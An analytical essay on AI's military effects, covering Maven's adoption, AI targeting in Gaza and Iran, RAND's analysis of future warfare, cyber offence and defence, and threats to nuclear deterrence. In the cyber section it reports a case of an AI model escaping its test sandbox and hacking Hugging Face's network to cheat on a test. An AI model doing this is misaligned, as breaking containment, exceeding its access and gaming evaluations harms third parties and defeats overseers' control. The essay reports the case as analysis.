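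NATO moved faster still. Its version of Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that it had met all the requirements of the alliance's operational command and been cleared for classified networks. An eight-person team got it there in little more than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe count Britain's "patchy" radio network in 1914 as widespread adoption. By that lenient standard, AI has spread through Western headquarters in about half the time radio took.

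But the milestone, which NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability", means only that the software works and officers are allowed to use it, not that they use it well. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, whose headquarters was about to receive the system, told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

Operational innovation has progressed less. The US Air Force breaks an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Maven helps staff complete these steps faster, but it does not replace them with a different way of fighting. John Arquilla, a defence analyst who wrote about the Iran war for Noema, complains that the Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on AI contains very little about battle doctrine.

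There are hints of newer ways of fighting. In a 2019 war game at Fort Benning, a small defending force that used AI to manage all its reconnaissance beat a much larger attacker that had people directing theirs. According to Tom's Hardware, the priority projects that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 include one for swarms of autonomous drones and one for AI agents that help carry out strikes. Either could change how forces fight, but the announcement doesn't show that units have learned new methods.

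Organisational adaptation has barely begun. DefenseScoop reports that the US Marine Corps now requires units to send situation reports through an app that runs inside Maven, which changes a daily routine. Colonel Arnel David, the American who runs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in November 2026 that admirals and generals support the system, but that officers of his own rank resist it and would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". With radio, the objections came from the most senior officers.

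Electricity eventually forced much larger changes on armed forces than an eight-person branch and a compulsory app. In 1899 Congress merged the US Navy's engineers with its ordinary officers, on the principle that every naval officer had to be something of an engineer. In 1942 Britain founded a corps to maintain and repair electrical and mechanical equipment, and it had 158,000 members by May 1945.

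China is harder to assess. Its strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps one side dominate the other's psychology and perception as well as the physical battlefield. Daniels judged in 2022 that this was long-term thinking and that Chinese forces had not reorganised around AI. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, list Chinese projects on autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, war gaming and decision support for commanders. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no battlefield results to compare with these plans.

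Daniels's forecast has held up well so far, though it has several years left to run. AI has sped up reconnaissance-strike, but the dominant pattern of operations has changed little. He least anticipated how quickly ordinary staff would get capable language models. He had expected new doctrine and reliable methods of testing AI to be early signs of upheaval. The Pentagon instead told its staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do exactly what its users intend.

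### Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023 was the first large test of AI for choosing targets. Sullivan reports that two Israeli systems, Lavender and Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), helped raise the number of targets identified there from 50 a year to 100 a day, roughly 700 times the old rate. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many of the targets were correct, and people who have studied the systems disagree sharply about this.

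Sullivan argues that target-finding software causes civilian deaths even when it identifies targets correctly. The law of war lets an attacker cause some civilian harm if it is proportionate to the military advantage of the strike. Lawyers apply that test to each strike separately, so nobody has to add up the civilian harm across strikes. If a program finds ten times as many lawful targets, an army can lawfully kill many more civilians.

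In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force sometimes ran short of targets. AI removed that shortage, but finding targets faster did not bring a quick victory, and it could not settle who would govern Gaza afterwards. When Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025, the war had lasted two years and Hamas still had weapons. Israel had badly weakened Hamas, but ground troops did much of this, and no published evidence separates their contribution from that of the software.

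### Five hundred targets a day

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran is the best evidence so far on tempo. American staffs used AI more than in any earlier war. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads or writes). That figure measures how much they used the tools, but not what for or how well. Less than 24 hours before the campaign began, the Pentagon had labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk because it limited military use of its models. American forces reportedly used its model, Claude, in the opening operations anyway.

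That dispute supports Ding and Dafoe's point that armed forces depend on civilian industry for a general-purpose technology. It also shows that people in the industry can have their own views, which Ding and Dafoe did not discuss. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested.

Arquilla estimates that the campaign averaged about 500 targets a day in its opening weeks. The official total of 13,000 over 38 days comes to about 340 a day. The Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims for 1,000 an hour, a rate that would cover all 13,000 in 13 hours.

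Even the actual pace of strikes may not have been new. In 2003 American aircraft used nearly 28,000 munitions against Iraq in about a month, and staffs chose the targets without machine learning. If each target took two or three munitions, they hit roughly 300 to 450 targets a day, about the same as over Iran. The comparison is crude, because the forces differed in size and many of the 2003 strikes supported ground troops. Still, a high daily count does not by itself show what AI added. AI may have let fewer people do the work, or let them do it with less warning, but the published totals don't include staffing or warning time.

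Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each one, which he calls a terrible rush for the person who has to approve it. This assumes that people consider targets one at a time. If a hundred teams shared the work, each would have five targets a day and several hours for each. His worry is much better founded at 1,000 targets an hour, because the same hundred teams, working around the clock, would have only six minutes for each.

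### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Arquilla puts the dead at 150, including 120 children. The school is next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility and opened about a decade ago. Arquilla writes that the strike was blamed on AI's use of data from before the school opened. A person approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images first.

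His account leaves AI's exact role unclear. Maven may have picked out the site and wrongly recommended it, or it may only have passed on an old, mistaken entry by human analysts, quickly getting it to someone who could act on it. Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to establish which happened.

Either way, the failure was in data and judgement, the two places Goldfarb and Lindsay had identified. The data were out of date, and the person who should have caught this did not look. Colonel David of NATO made a similar complaint about his own organisation in a speech reported by AFCEA: "We're drowning with data, but we're starving for wisdom and strategic insight."

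Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on out-of-date maps. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. But a fast system can make such errors more likely if it leaves people less time, or less inclination, to check. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, as a common objection to decision-support software. The paper separates such software from weapons that attack without human approval, because a criticism of one often does not apply to the other. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the children's deaths in Minab, because a person approved the attack.

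Strikes also hit nearly two dozen other schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks. Arquilla sees the pressure for speed as the main cause. He may be right, but he gives no error rate for an earlier campaign without AI, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the software made the bombing more or less careful.

### Tempo and outcome

Arquilla concludes that strategic air power "failed yet again" in the campaign, since the bombing did not cow Iran's government into submission. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has praised the campaign's precision and effects. The two men are applying different standards, and the official count of targets measures only destruction. The campaign clearly did some damage to Iran's forces, but it failed if the aim was to make Iran submit or to bring down its government.

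This failure is better evidence about bombing than about AI. Arquilla reviews the American record and finds that bombing alone brought a draw in Korea and defeat in Vietnam. It contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999 but did very little damage to the Serbian troops hidden there. Someone who knew this record and nothing about AI would have forecast the result in Iran correctly. The campaign therefore counts against the hope that AI would let air forces win wars alone, but it is poor evidence about AI in other kinds of fighting. Arquilla expects AI-guided drones that support troops to transform tactics.

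Faster targeting has so far sped up war less than its advocates wanted, and there is no good evidence that it has changed who wins. One reason is that an air force that could choose 1,000 targets an hour would still need the aircraft, bombs and missiles to hit them, and the United States has run low on precision munitions in much smaller campaigns. In this respect Maven resembles the first electric motors, which owners put into factories designed for steam. The Pentagon's plan to buy more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027 could make up part of the shortfall.

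The more useful applications of AI may be less visible. The US Air Force uses it to predict when aircraft will need repair and to keep distant bases stocked with weapons. Arquilla, who harshly criticizes AI-aided bombing, thinks AI does both of these jobs extremely well. Ding and Dafoe would expect most of AI's military value to come from work like this, which a count of targets per day doesn't measure.

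## If machines out-think people, which limits on war remain?

Some limits on war, such as a shortage of bombs, don't depend on how well anybody thinks. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), seven analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, suppose that AI has removed human intelligence as a bottleneck and ask what would still make fighting hard. They divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and attack against defence in cyberspace.

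The RAND analysts assume advanced AI in its strongest form, and no armed force has anything like it. The assumption makes a good test of the continuity argument, because slow staffs or a shortage of experts cannot explain any limit that remains under it. The analysts advise American forces to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They expect armed forces that only add AI to their present methods to lose to forces that rethink those methods.

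### Nine times better and still beaten

In the analysts' main example, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes it, 950 cheaper, simpler autonomous fighters defeat 300 superb ones, even though each superb aircraft is nine times as effective. The calculation uses equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War.

Suppose every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting and how good each one is:

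losses of S per minute = p × P

losses of P per minute = s × S

Here S and P are the numbers of superb and plain aircraft still flying, and s and p are the numbers of enemy aircraft that each superb and each plain aircraft shoots down per minute. If p is 0.01 and s is 0.09, the 950 plain aircraft destroy 9.5 superb ones in the first minute, or 3.2 per cent of them. The 300 superb aircraft destroy 27 plain ones, or 2.8 per cent. The superb force loses a larger share of its aircraft, so it falls further behind every minute.

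As the battle goes on, s × S² and p × P² both fall at the same rate, 2 × s × p × S × P, so the difference between them never changes. This is the square law. It makes a force's strength its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

- superb aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- plain aircraft: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The difference is 92,500, and its square root is about 304, so about 304 plain aircraft are still flying when the last superb one is gone. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. A force outnumbered three to one therefore has to be nine times as good to draw.

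The RAND analysts point to the Me 262, a German jet fighter that in 1945 was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. They suggest that no side is likely to get a much larger edge than that over a sophisticated opponent.

They argue that AI lowers the cost of fielding large numbers of aircraft. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the superb aircraft cost as much as a J-20 and the plain ones as much as the robot, 950 plain aircraft would cost the same as 202 superb ones, so the side with the plain aircraft would win while spending a third less than its opponent. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more. Robots also need no pilot training, and an air force can store them for years like missiles.

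### When the square law fails

The example's result depends heavily on the number nine, because the superb aircraft would win if they were slightly more than ten times as good. American tank crews did far better than ten to one against Iraq's Republican Guard in 1991, though the Guard was badly trained. RAND's ceiling therefore applies to opponents of similar skill, which a country whose AI was years ahead would not face.

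Lanchester also assumed that everyone can fight at once, that nobody wastes shots on an aircraft that is already doomed, that each side shoots equally well to the end, and that nobody retreats or gets reinforcements. If the plain force instead arrives in small groups, so that the aircraft can only fight one against one, each superb aircraft destroys nine enemies on average before it is lost, and the number of aircraft is no longer squared in the calculation.

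| How the aircraft meet | Strength of 300 superb aircraft | Strength of 950 plain aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | Plain aircraft win, 304 left |
| One against one | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | Superb aircraft win, about 194 left |

A force of cheap aircraft has to bring them together at the right moment, and better software only partly solves that problem. Small, cheap aircraft usually have a shorter range than expensive ones, and 950 of them need many runways or launchers, which the enemy can attack. They also need missiles, which cost the same whichever aircraft carries them.

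Historical tests of the law have had mixed results. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel found that Lanchester's equations closely reproduced the daily number of American troops on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had no daily count of the Japanese. Analysts who later fitted the equations to daily records from the 1943 battle of Kursk found that none of the basic versions fitted well. The law shows why numbers matter so much, but it leaves out hiding, which is how armies have survived deadlier weapons for two centuries.

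### Hiding from a machine that sees everything

Many people in the defence industry expect AI to make hiding nearly impossible. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril, who wrote that the world "is becoming one giant sensor". The RAND analysts, however, expect the fog of war to remain and perhaps thicken, partly for a mathematical reason.

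A headquarters that receives reports from several sensors has to work out which reports describe the same object. If two sensors each see ten vehicles, there are 3.6 million ways to pair up their reports, but a standard method finds the best pairing quickly. With three or more sensors the problem becomes NP-hard. No known method always finds the best answer without the computing time growing extremely fast as the number of objects rises, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

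This limit is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to exact answers in the hardest cases. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet delivery firms routinely find very good routes. A commander can likewise manage with a very good approximate answer. But an enemy can deliberately try to create the hardest cases, for example by mixing decoys closely with real vehicles.

A firmer limit is that no computer can find information that the sensors did not collect. Suppose a country has 100 real missile launchers and 900 decoys, and a sensor tells them apart correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will flag 95 launchers and 45 decoys as real. If its errors are random, looking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to under 1 per cent. But if the decoys match a launcher's heat and radar echo, the errors are not random, and looking a thousand times will not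 correct them.

AI can also plan the deception. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary by Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, raised this possibility. Geist also co-wrote the 2026 report, so the two sources are not independent. The 2026 report describes "fog of war machines", programs that would run deception continuously. Such a program would optimise for the enemy's confusion by placing physical and electronic decoys, timing real movements for when no satellite is overhead, sending false radio traffic, and sometimes letting the enemy see real forces where that would mislead him most. Past successes, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, and few armies can count on having them.

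An army can see all of its enemy's forces and still misjudge what they will do. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the Romans at Cannae in 216 BC could see virtually all of Hannibal's army but marched into his trap because they misread his intentions. In August 2024, Ukraine gathered several brigades near the border and surprised Russia in the Kursk region, although both sides were flying drones constantly. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists AI and uncrewed systems among six technologies that are changing deception.

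The RAND argument is strongest for things that are small, mobile and easy to imitate. An airfield or an aircraft carrier cannot hide among decoys for long. A decoy that fools cameras, heat sensors and radar together may cost nearly as much as the real thing, and the side that is searching will have AI too. The analysts have good reasons to think that armies will still be able to hide some of their forces, but they cannot say how many or for how long, which will depend partly on the price of decoys.

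### What headquarters cannot know

The RAND analysts expect mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, to survive even if one artificial general could direct everybody. Units at the front and headquarters each know things the other does not, and better thinking at both levels does not close that gap.

Part of this gap is physical. A thousand drones that each send video at five megabits a second produce five gigabits a second in total, over radio links that the enemy is trying to jam. A signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes about a quarter of a second to reach a distant pilot, and the pilot's command takes as long to return. That half-second delay hardly matters against a parked truck, but an interceptor flying at 300 metres a second covers about 150 metres in that time.

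Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat this unequal knowledge as a pillar of mission command instead of a defect. They want AI to condense reports from the field on their way up and distil guidance into short instructions on its way down. But condensing a report means leaving things out, and a program at the front cannot always identify which details headquarters will need. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to draw up courses of action. Such a trial can test how well a machine plans with the facts its organisers supply, but in war no headquarters has all the facts.

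CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also argues against centralisation because China intends to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, which makes a large central staff an attractive target. CSIS recommends smaller staffs that use AI agents to do in minutes what now takes days. Similarly, Lacey describes a much faster war between two AGIs, in which he argues that a clear statement of the commander's intent becomes decisive because nobody will have time to correct a vague one.

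Leaders may still centralise command. When drone video became available in the 2000s, some generals began watching small actions from distant headquarters and intervening in them. The RAND analysts have explained what would work best, but an armed force can ignore that without serious harm until it fights one that applies it.

### Attack and defence in cyberspace

The analysts are most optimistic about cyberspace. Attackers have the advantage today because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect all of it. If AI tools write software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have much less to exploit. The analysts concede that AI systems will also become targets. An enemy who took over the AI that monitors a network's security would control the network's defences.

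Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will gain in the short run and defenders in the long run. It cites a case in which an AI model taking a test found a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The model then broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped it detect the intruder almost at once.

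Even if AI found every software flaw tomorrow, defenders would need time to benefit. A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and hospitals, power stations and warships often run old software for years. Attackers with AI could search that software for flaws while its owners were still waiting to replace it.

Computing costs may also keep the advantage with attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from CNAS, points out that the best AI is becoming more expensive to run. A defender may not be able to afford checking every system with it, while an attacker can concentrate on one. But software companies can spread the cost in a way that attackers can't, because checking a program once before release protects every customer. They also have the source code to work from.

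Better programming cannot remove every weakness. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are very slow to solve by any publicly known method, such as factoring very large numbers. If an AI found a fast method, anyone using it could read the encrypted messages, however well the software was written. Defenders can switch to newer standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. But replacing every old system will take years, and an enemy who has stored messages encrypted the old way may be able to read them later.

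The long-run optimism still makes sense, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and every repair removes one, but nobody knows how long the short run will last. People disputed whether cyberspace favours attackers well before AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards thinking it does but have reached no consensus.

Cyberattacks have not yet decided a war. Russia disabled thousands of Ukrainian satellite modems on the morning it invaded in 2022, and Ukraine fought on. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the limited strategic results of such operations above all to a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to ease. If he is right, the record of cyberwar so far is a poor guide to its future, because it reflects a human limit.

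### Could AI find the weapons meant for retaliation?

Nuclear weapons prevent any country from gaining total dominance as long as its rivals can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that this would hold even for a country with advanced AI. They also argued that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more for global security than its boost to economies or conventional forces.

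Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, as with missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them, as with missiles on trucks and submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy has undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut hiding. They calculate that an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 74 per cent in 2017. With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, that improvement, which was made without AI, cuts the number of surviving silos from about 42 to about 13.

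Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, recalls that Lieber and Press had published an article more than ten years earlier asking whether mutual assured destruction was ending. It had not ended by 2017, and no nuclear power has attempted a disarming strike since. Critics of Lieber and Press focused on submarines. One objection in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), the published exchange between the two sides, was that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

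AI has renewed the dispute over whether nuclear weapons can stay hidden. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists a "transparent ocean" and AI that pinpoints mobile launchers among the breakthroughs that could upset the nuclear balance. Geist disputes such forecasts in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that finding hidden weapons would remain hard even for very capable machines, and that the side hiding them could use AI to deceive. Lin (2025) sums up the lesson under the heading "More Data Is Not the Answer", in a review that calls the book essential reading.

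### The sea

Smarter machines could not change how strongly seawater absorbs radio waves and light. Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. At ten kilohertz, a frequency that navies use to send messages to submerged submarines, a signal falls to 37 per cent of its strength every 2.5 metres. A radar signal falls that much within about a centimetre. Blue-green light travels furthest, and in the clearest ocean water it falls that much in perhaps 40 metres. Laser light that reached a submarine 200 metres down and returned would have travelled 400 metres, so only about one part in 20,000 would be left.

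Sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies listen for submarines. In open water, sound weakens with the square of the distance. If engineers cut a submarine's noise to a quarter, a listener has to be within half the distance to hear it, and each listening device covers only a quarter as much sea. AI can help to pick out a faint, regular hum from the noise of waves, ships and shrimp, but only if the hum reaches a microphone.

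Somebody could still search for a submarine by brute force. Suppose it might be anywhere in 20 million square kilometres of ocean, about an eighth of the Pacific, and that robotic listening devices cover the area without overlapping, at a guessed price of $100,000 each.

| Distance at which a device hears the submarine | Devices needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 64,000 | $6 billion |
| 3 km | 710,000 | $71 billion |
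| 1 km | 6.4 million | $640 billion |

A rich country could afford the fleet in the top row, so RAND's argument that machines can be bought cheaply in large numbers weakens its argument about hiding. The fleet in the bottom row would cost close to as much as some recent American defence budgets. The devices would also need power for months and some way to report, and any sound they made would help the submarine's owner find and destroy them. The owner would probably see the fleet being built years before it was ready, and could respond by building quieter submarines or filling the sea with decoys that sound like submarines.

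### Missiles on trucks

Physics offers much less protection on land. Radar satellites can detect mobile launchers at night and through cloud, so the difficulty is tracking a launcher until a warhead arrives. In 15 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can reach any point within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If a 100-kiloton warhead wrecks a launcher within three kilometres, an attacker needs about 11 warheads to cover that area, and about 45 after half an hour. Roads reduce these numbers, while tunnels and forests raise them.

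Iraq's mobile Scuds escaped American aircraft in 1991, but drones in Ukraine now hit vehicles within minutes. Mobile launchers are protected by the attacker's shortage of satellites, drones and people to study their pictures. AI that constantly watched every road in a country could remove much of that protection. A launcher hidden in a garage or among good decoys is safer, for the same reasons that armies are.

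### Finding nearly all of them

A disarming strike has to get almost everything, on the first attempt, without a rehearsal. If an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the arithmetic is unforgiving:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

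This result depends on the chances of finding each launcher being independent. If all the launchers report their positions in the same code, an attacker who breaks it could find every one, so a 95 per cent chance of breaking the code would be a 95 per cent chance of finding them all. A very capable AI looks most dangerous to a second strike in cases like this, because one discovery could reveal a hundred hiding places. Small arsenals are also more vulnerable. Britain and France each normally keep a single missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker has to find only one.

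Missile defence would also help a state that strikes first, because it would have to stop only the missiles that survived the strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, makes this point but notes that the other side could get around the defence by delivering warheads by torpedo or stealth bomber, or by smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance. Decoys help the retaliating side too, because in the vacuum of space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an interceptor has to tell them apart.

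AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* expects AI-assisted research to make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s. The article is right to worry about a gap between countries, because two equal sides could cancel out each other's discoveries, but forecasts with dates like this one have mostly failed. A Lawfare article replying to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the other side. It observes that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards, and that the first ones contained "no computing equipment of any kind". A country that feared hackers could go back to simpler weapons.

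Even a vulnerable arsenal may deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes the optimists' view that even a small chance of retaliation will hold an attacker back. Brodie held a similar view in 1946. Evidence as of 2026 suggests that AI is more likely to threaten mobile missiles than submarines, and more likely to threaten the arsenals of small nuclear powers than those of the United States, Russia or, as it builds more weapons, China.

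### Fear of a first strike

Leaders may act as if they could lose their second strike even while they still have it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists better tracking of submarines and missiles among the ways AI could undermine mutually assured destruction, and adds that the mere impression of such an ability could do the same. A worried government can spread its weapons out, give junior officers permission to fire, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. It can also turn to automation, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand, a system designed to make retaliation possible even if a first strike had killed the leadership.

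*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the arguments about such systems. Automation could make retaliation more certain, and AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning. But one night in September 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and he had reasons that no one had programmed into the system. In the same period, Soviet intelligence was using a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officers abroad supplied it with alarming reports that some of them did not believe, because Moscow had asked for such reports.

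*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that decisions might be more rational if AI made them, but doubts that every nuclear power would keep people in charge, since automatic retaliation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. Cyberattacks add to the danger, because a government that cannot be sure whether an enemy's AI has entered its command network has a reason to fire before the network fails.

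Deception can be dangerous in the same way. In Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an American special operations leader says that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely. Deception that protects a submarine also hides how strong each side is, and governments that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight.

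### Physical limits and human ones

Different kinds of limits on war remain if machines out-think people, but only some of them support the continuity argument.

| Limit | Kind | What advanced AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater absorbs light and radio | Physical | Nothing, except build and direct more sensors |
| Sensors cannot separate a perfect decoy from the real thing | Physical | Invent new sensors; the hider can invent new decoys |
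| Matching many sensor reports exactly takes too long | Mathematical | Find better approximations |
| Jamming and distance separate the front from headquarters | Physical | Let machines at the front decide more |
| Weapons need factories, metal, explosives and fuel | Physical | Speed up design and production, probably over years |
| Software has flaws | Mostly human | Remove most of them eventually, after finding them for attackers too |
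| Armed forces lack pilots, analysts and hackers | Human | Remove the shortage |
| Leaders distrust machines, or trust them too much | Human | Little, unless the leaders change their minds |

Physical limits make a war slower and more expensive, but most of them don't determine who wins. A country with better AI and more factories than its enemy would face the same obstacles, such as seawater and jamming, and could still overwhelm that enemy. Many of the limits on armies in the wars since 1991 have been human, from crews who could not dig in their tanks to headquarters that ran out of analysts. Advanced AI would remove many of these human limits, probably for one country before its rivals.

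## What is the case that advanced AI breaks with the past?

People who expect advanced AI to break with the past rarely start from a particular weapon. Some argue that AI can do almost any kind of skilled work, or that it can speed up research, including research on AI. Others argue that it has tendencies its makers only partly control, or that it could give a few people the destructive power of a state. They all think AI differs from earlier military technologies in the ways that matter, but for different reasons, so a reader can accept one argument and reject the rest.

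### A supply of skilled labour

The broadest argument treats AI as a source of workers:

1. Armed forces depend on skilled work, from planning and intelligence analysis to engineering and programming.
2. AI agents already do part of this work, and later systems will do nearly all of it.
3. Anyone who has a program that does a job well can run as many copies as their computers allow.
4. So a country with enough computers will stop being short of skilled people, in every field at about the same time.

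Electricity could drive the machines in a factory, but people had to work out how to rearrange the factory around them. AI might do both. If it made the skills of planners, engineers and instructors abundant, an army could rewrite its procedures and fix its software much faster than any army has before. Opponents would adapt faster too, because countering a new weapon also depends on skilled people.

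The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest task a model can finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026, more than ten doublings in about four years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could manage "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

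But finishing a well-defined task half the time is a long way from doing a job. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the work in between, a model would complete it about 3 per cent of the time. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it sets for people. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

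Defenders of the labour argument can reply that AI need not replace whole employees to end a shortage. A headquarters with too few analysts gains a lot from drafts that are two-thirds right, as long as somebody has time to check them. This reply is convincing for staff work that people can check quickly but weak for high-speed targeting, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

A second objection is that armies have to be willing to change. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, calls AI a family of general-purpose technologies and expects its effect on the balance of power to depend on culture, doctrine and organisation as well as on the technology. An AI agent can draft a new doctrine overnight, but it cannot order officers to change how they work. War makes armies less tolerant of officers who resist change, so a country that was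 losing would probably adapt faster.

It is also unclear which side would benefit if AI made skill cheap. The Republican Guard lost so badly in 1991 partly because its crews did not know how to dig in a tank, which anyone with a phone could now learn from an AI model. But a model could not make the crews practise, or make an officer who feared his own government use his initiative. Still, if both sides can buy expert advice, the gap in skill that made new weapons so deadly in the Gulf War might narrow. The labour argument is therefore a good reason to expect large changes in tools and battles, but not a basis for predicting who would win.

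### A lead in research that keeps growing

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all rivals. He argued that whether one project gains such a lead depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In past technology races the leader was usually ahead by months or a few years. If the change takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

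The military version of the argument runs as follows:

1. AI that does AI research helps to build better AI, which does the research faster still.
2. A lead of months at the start can therefore become a lead of many years in what each side's AI can do.
3. The leader can use its AI to invent and build weapons faster than rivals can adapt.
4. The resulting advantage would overcome every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

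Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*. He expects "billions of automated scientists and engineers and technicians" to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than ten years. He compares the outcome to the Gulf War, in which he says the Coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The Coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

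Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in ten years, ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a three-year lead would equal six. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but he thinks the advances would not have to be "godlike" to be decisive.

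A six-year lead would matter, but some countries with shorter leads have gained less from them than they hoped. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and during that time the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

### Does the Gulf War support the analogy?

In one respect, the Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's case more strongly than he claims. Lissner (2016) recalls in *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War* that American forces dramatically outperformed expectations. A very large lead may therefore be hard to see until someone uses it. A government that sees nothing alarming in its rival's AI could be underestimating it, as most analysts underestimated American forces in 1990.

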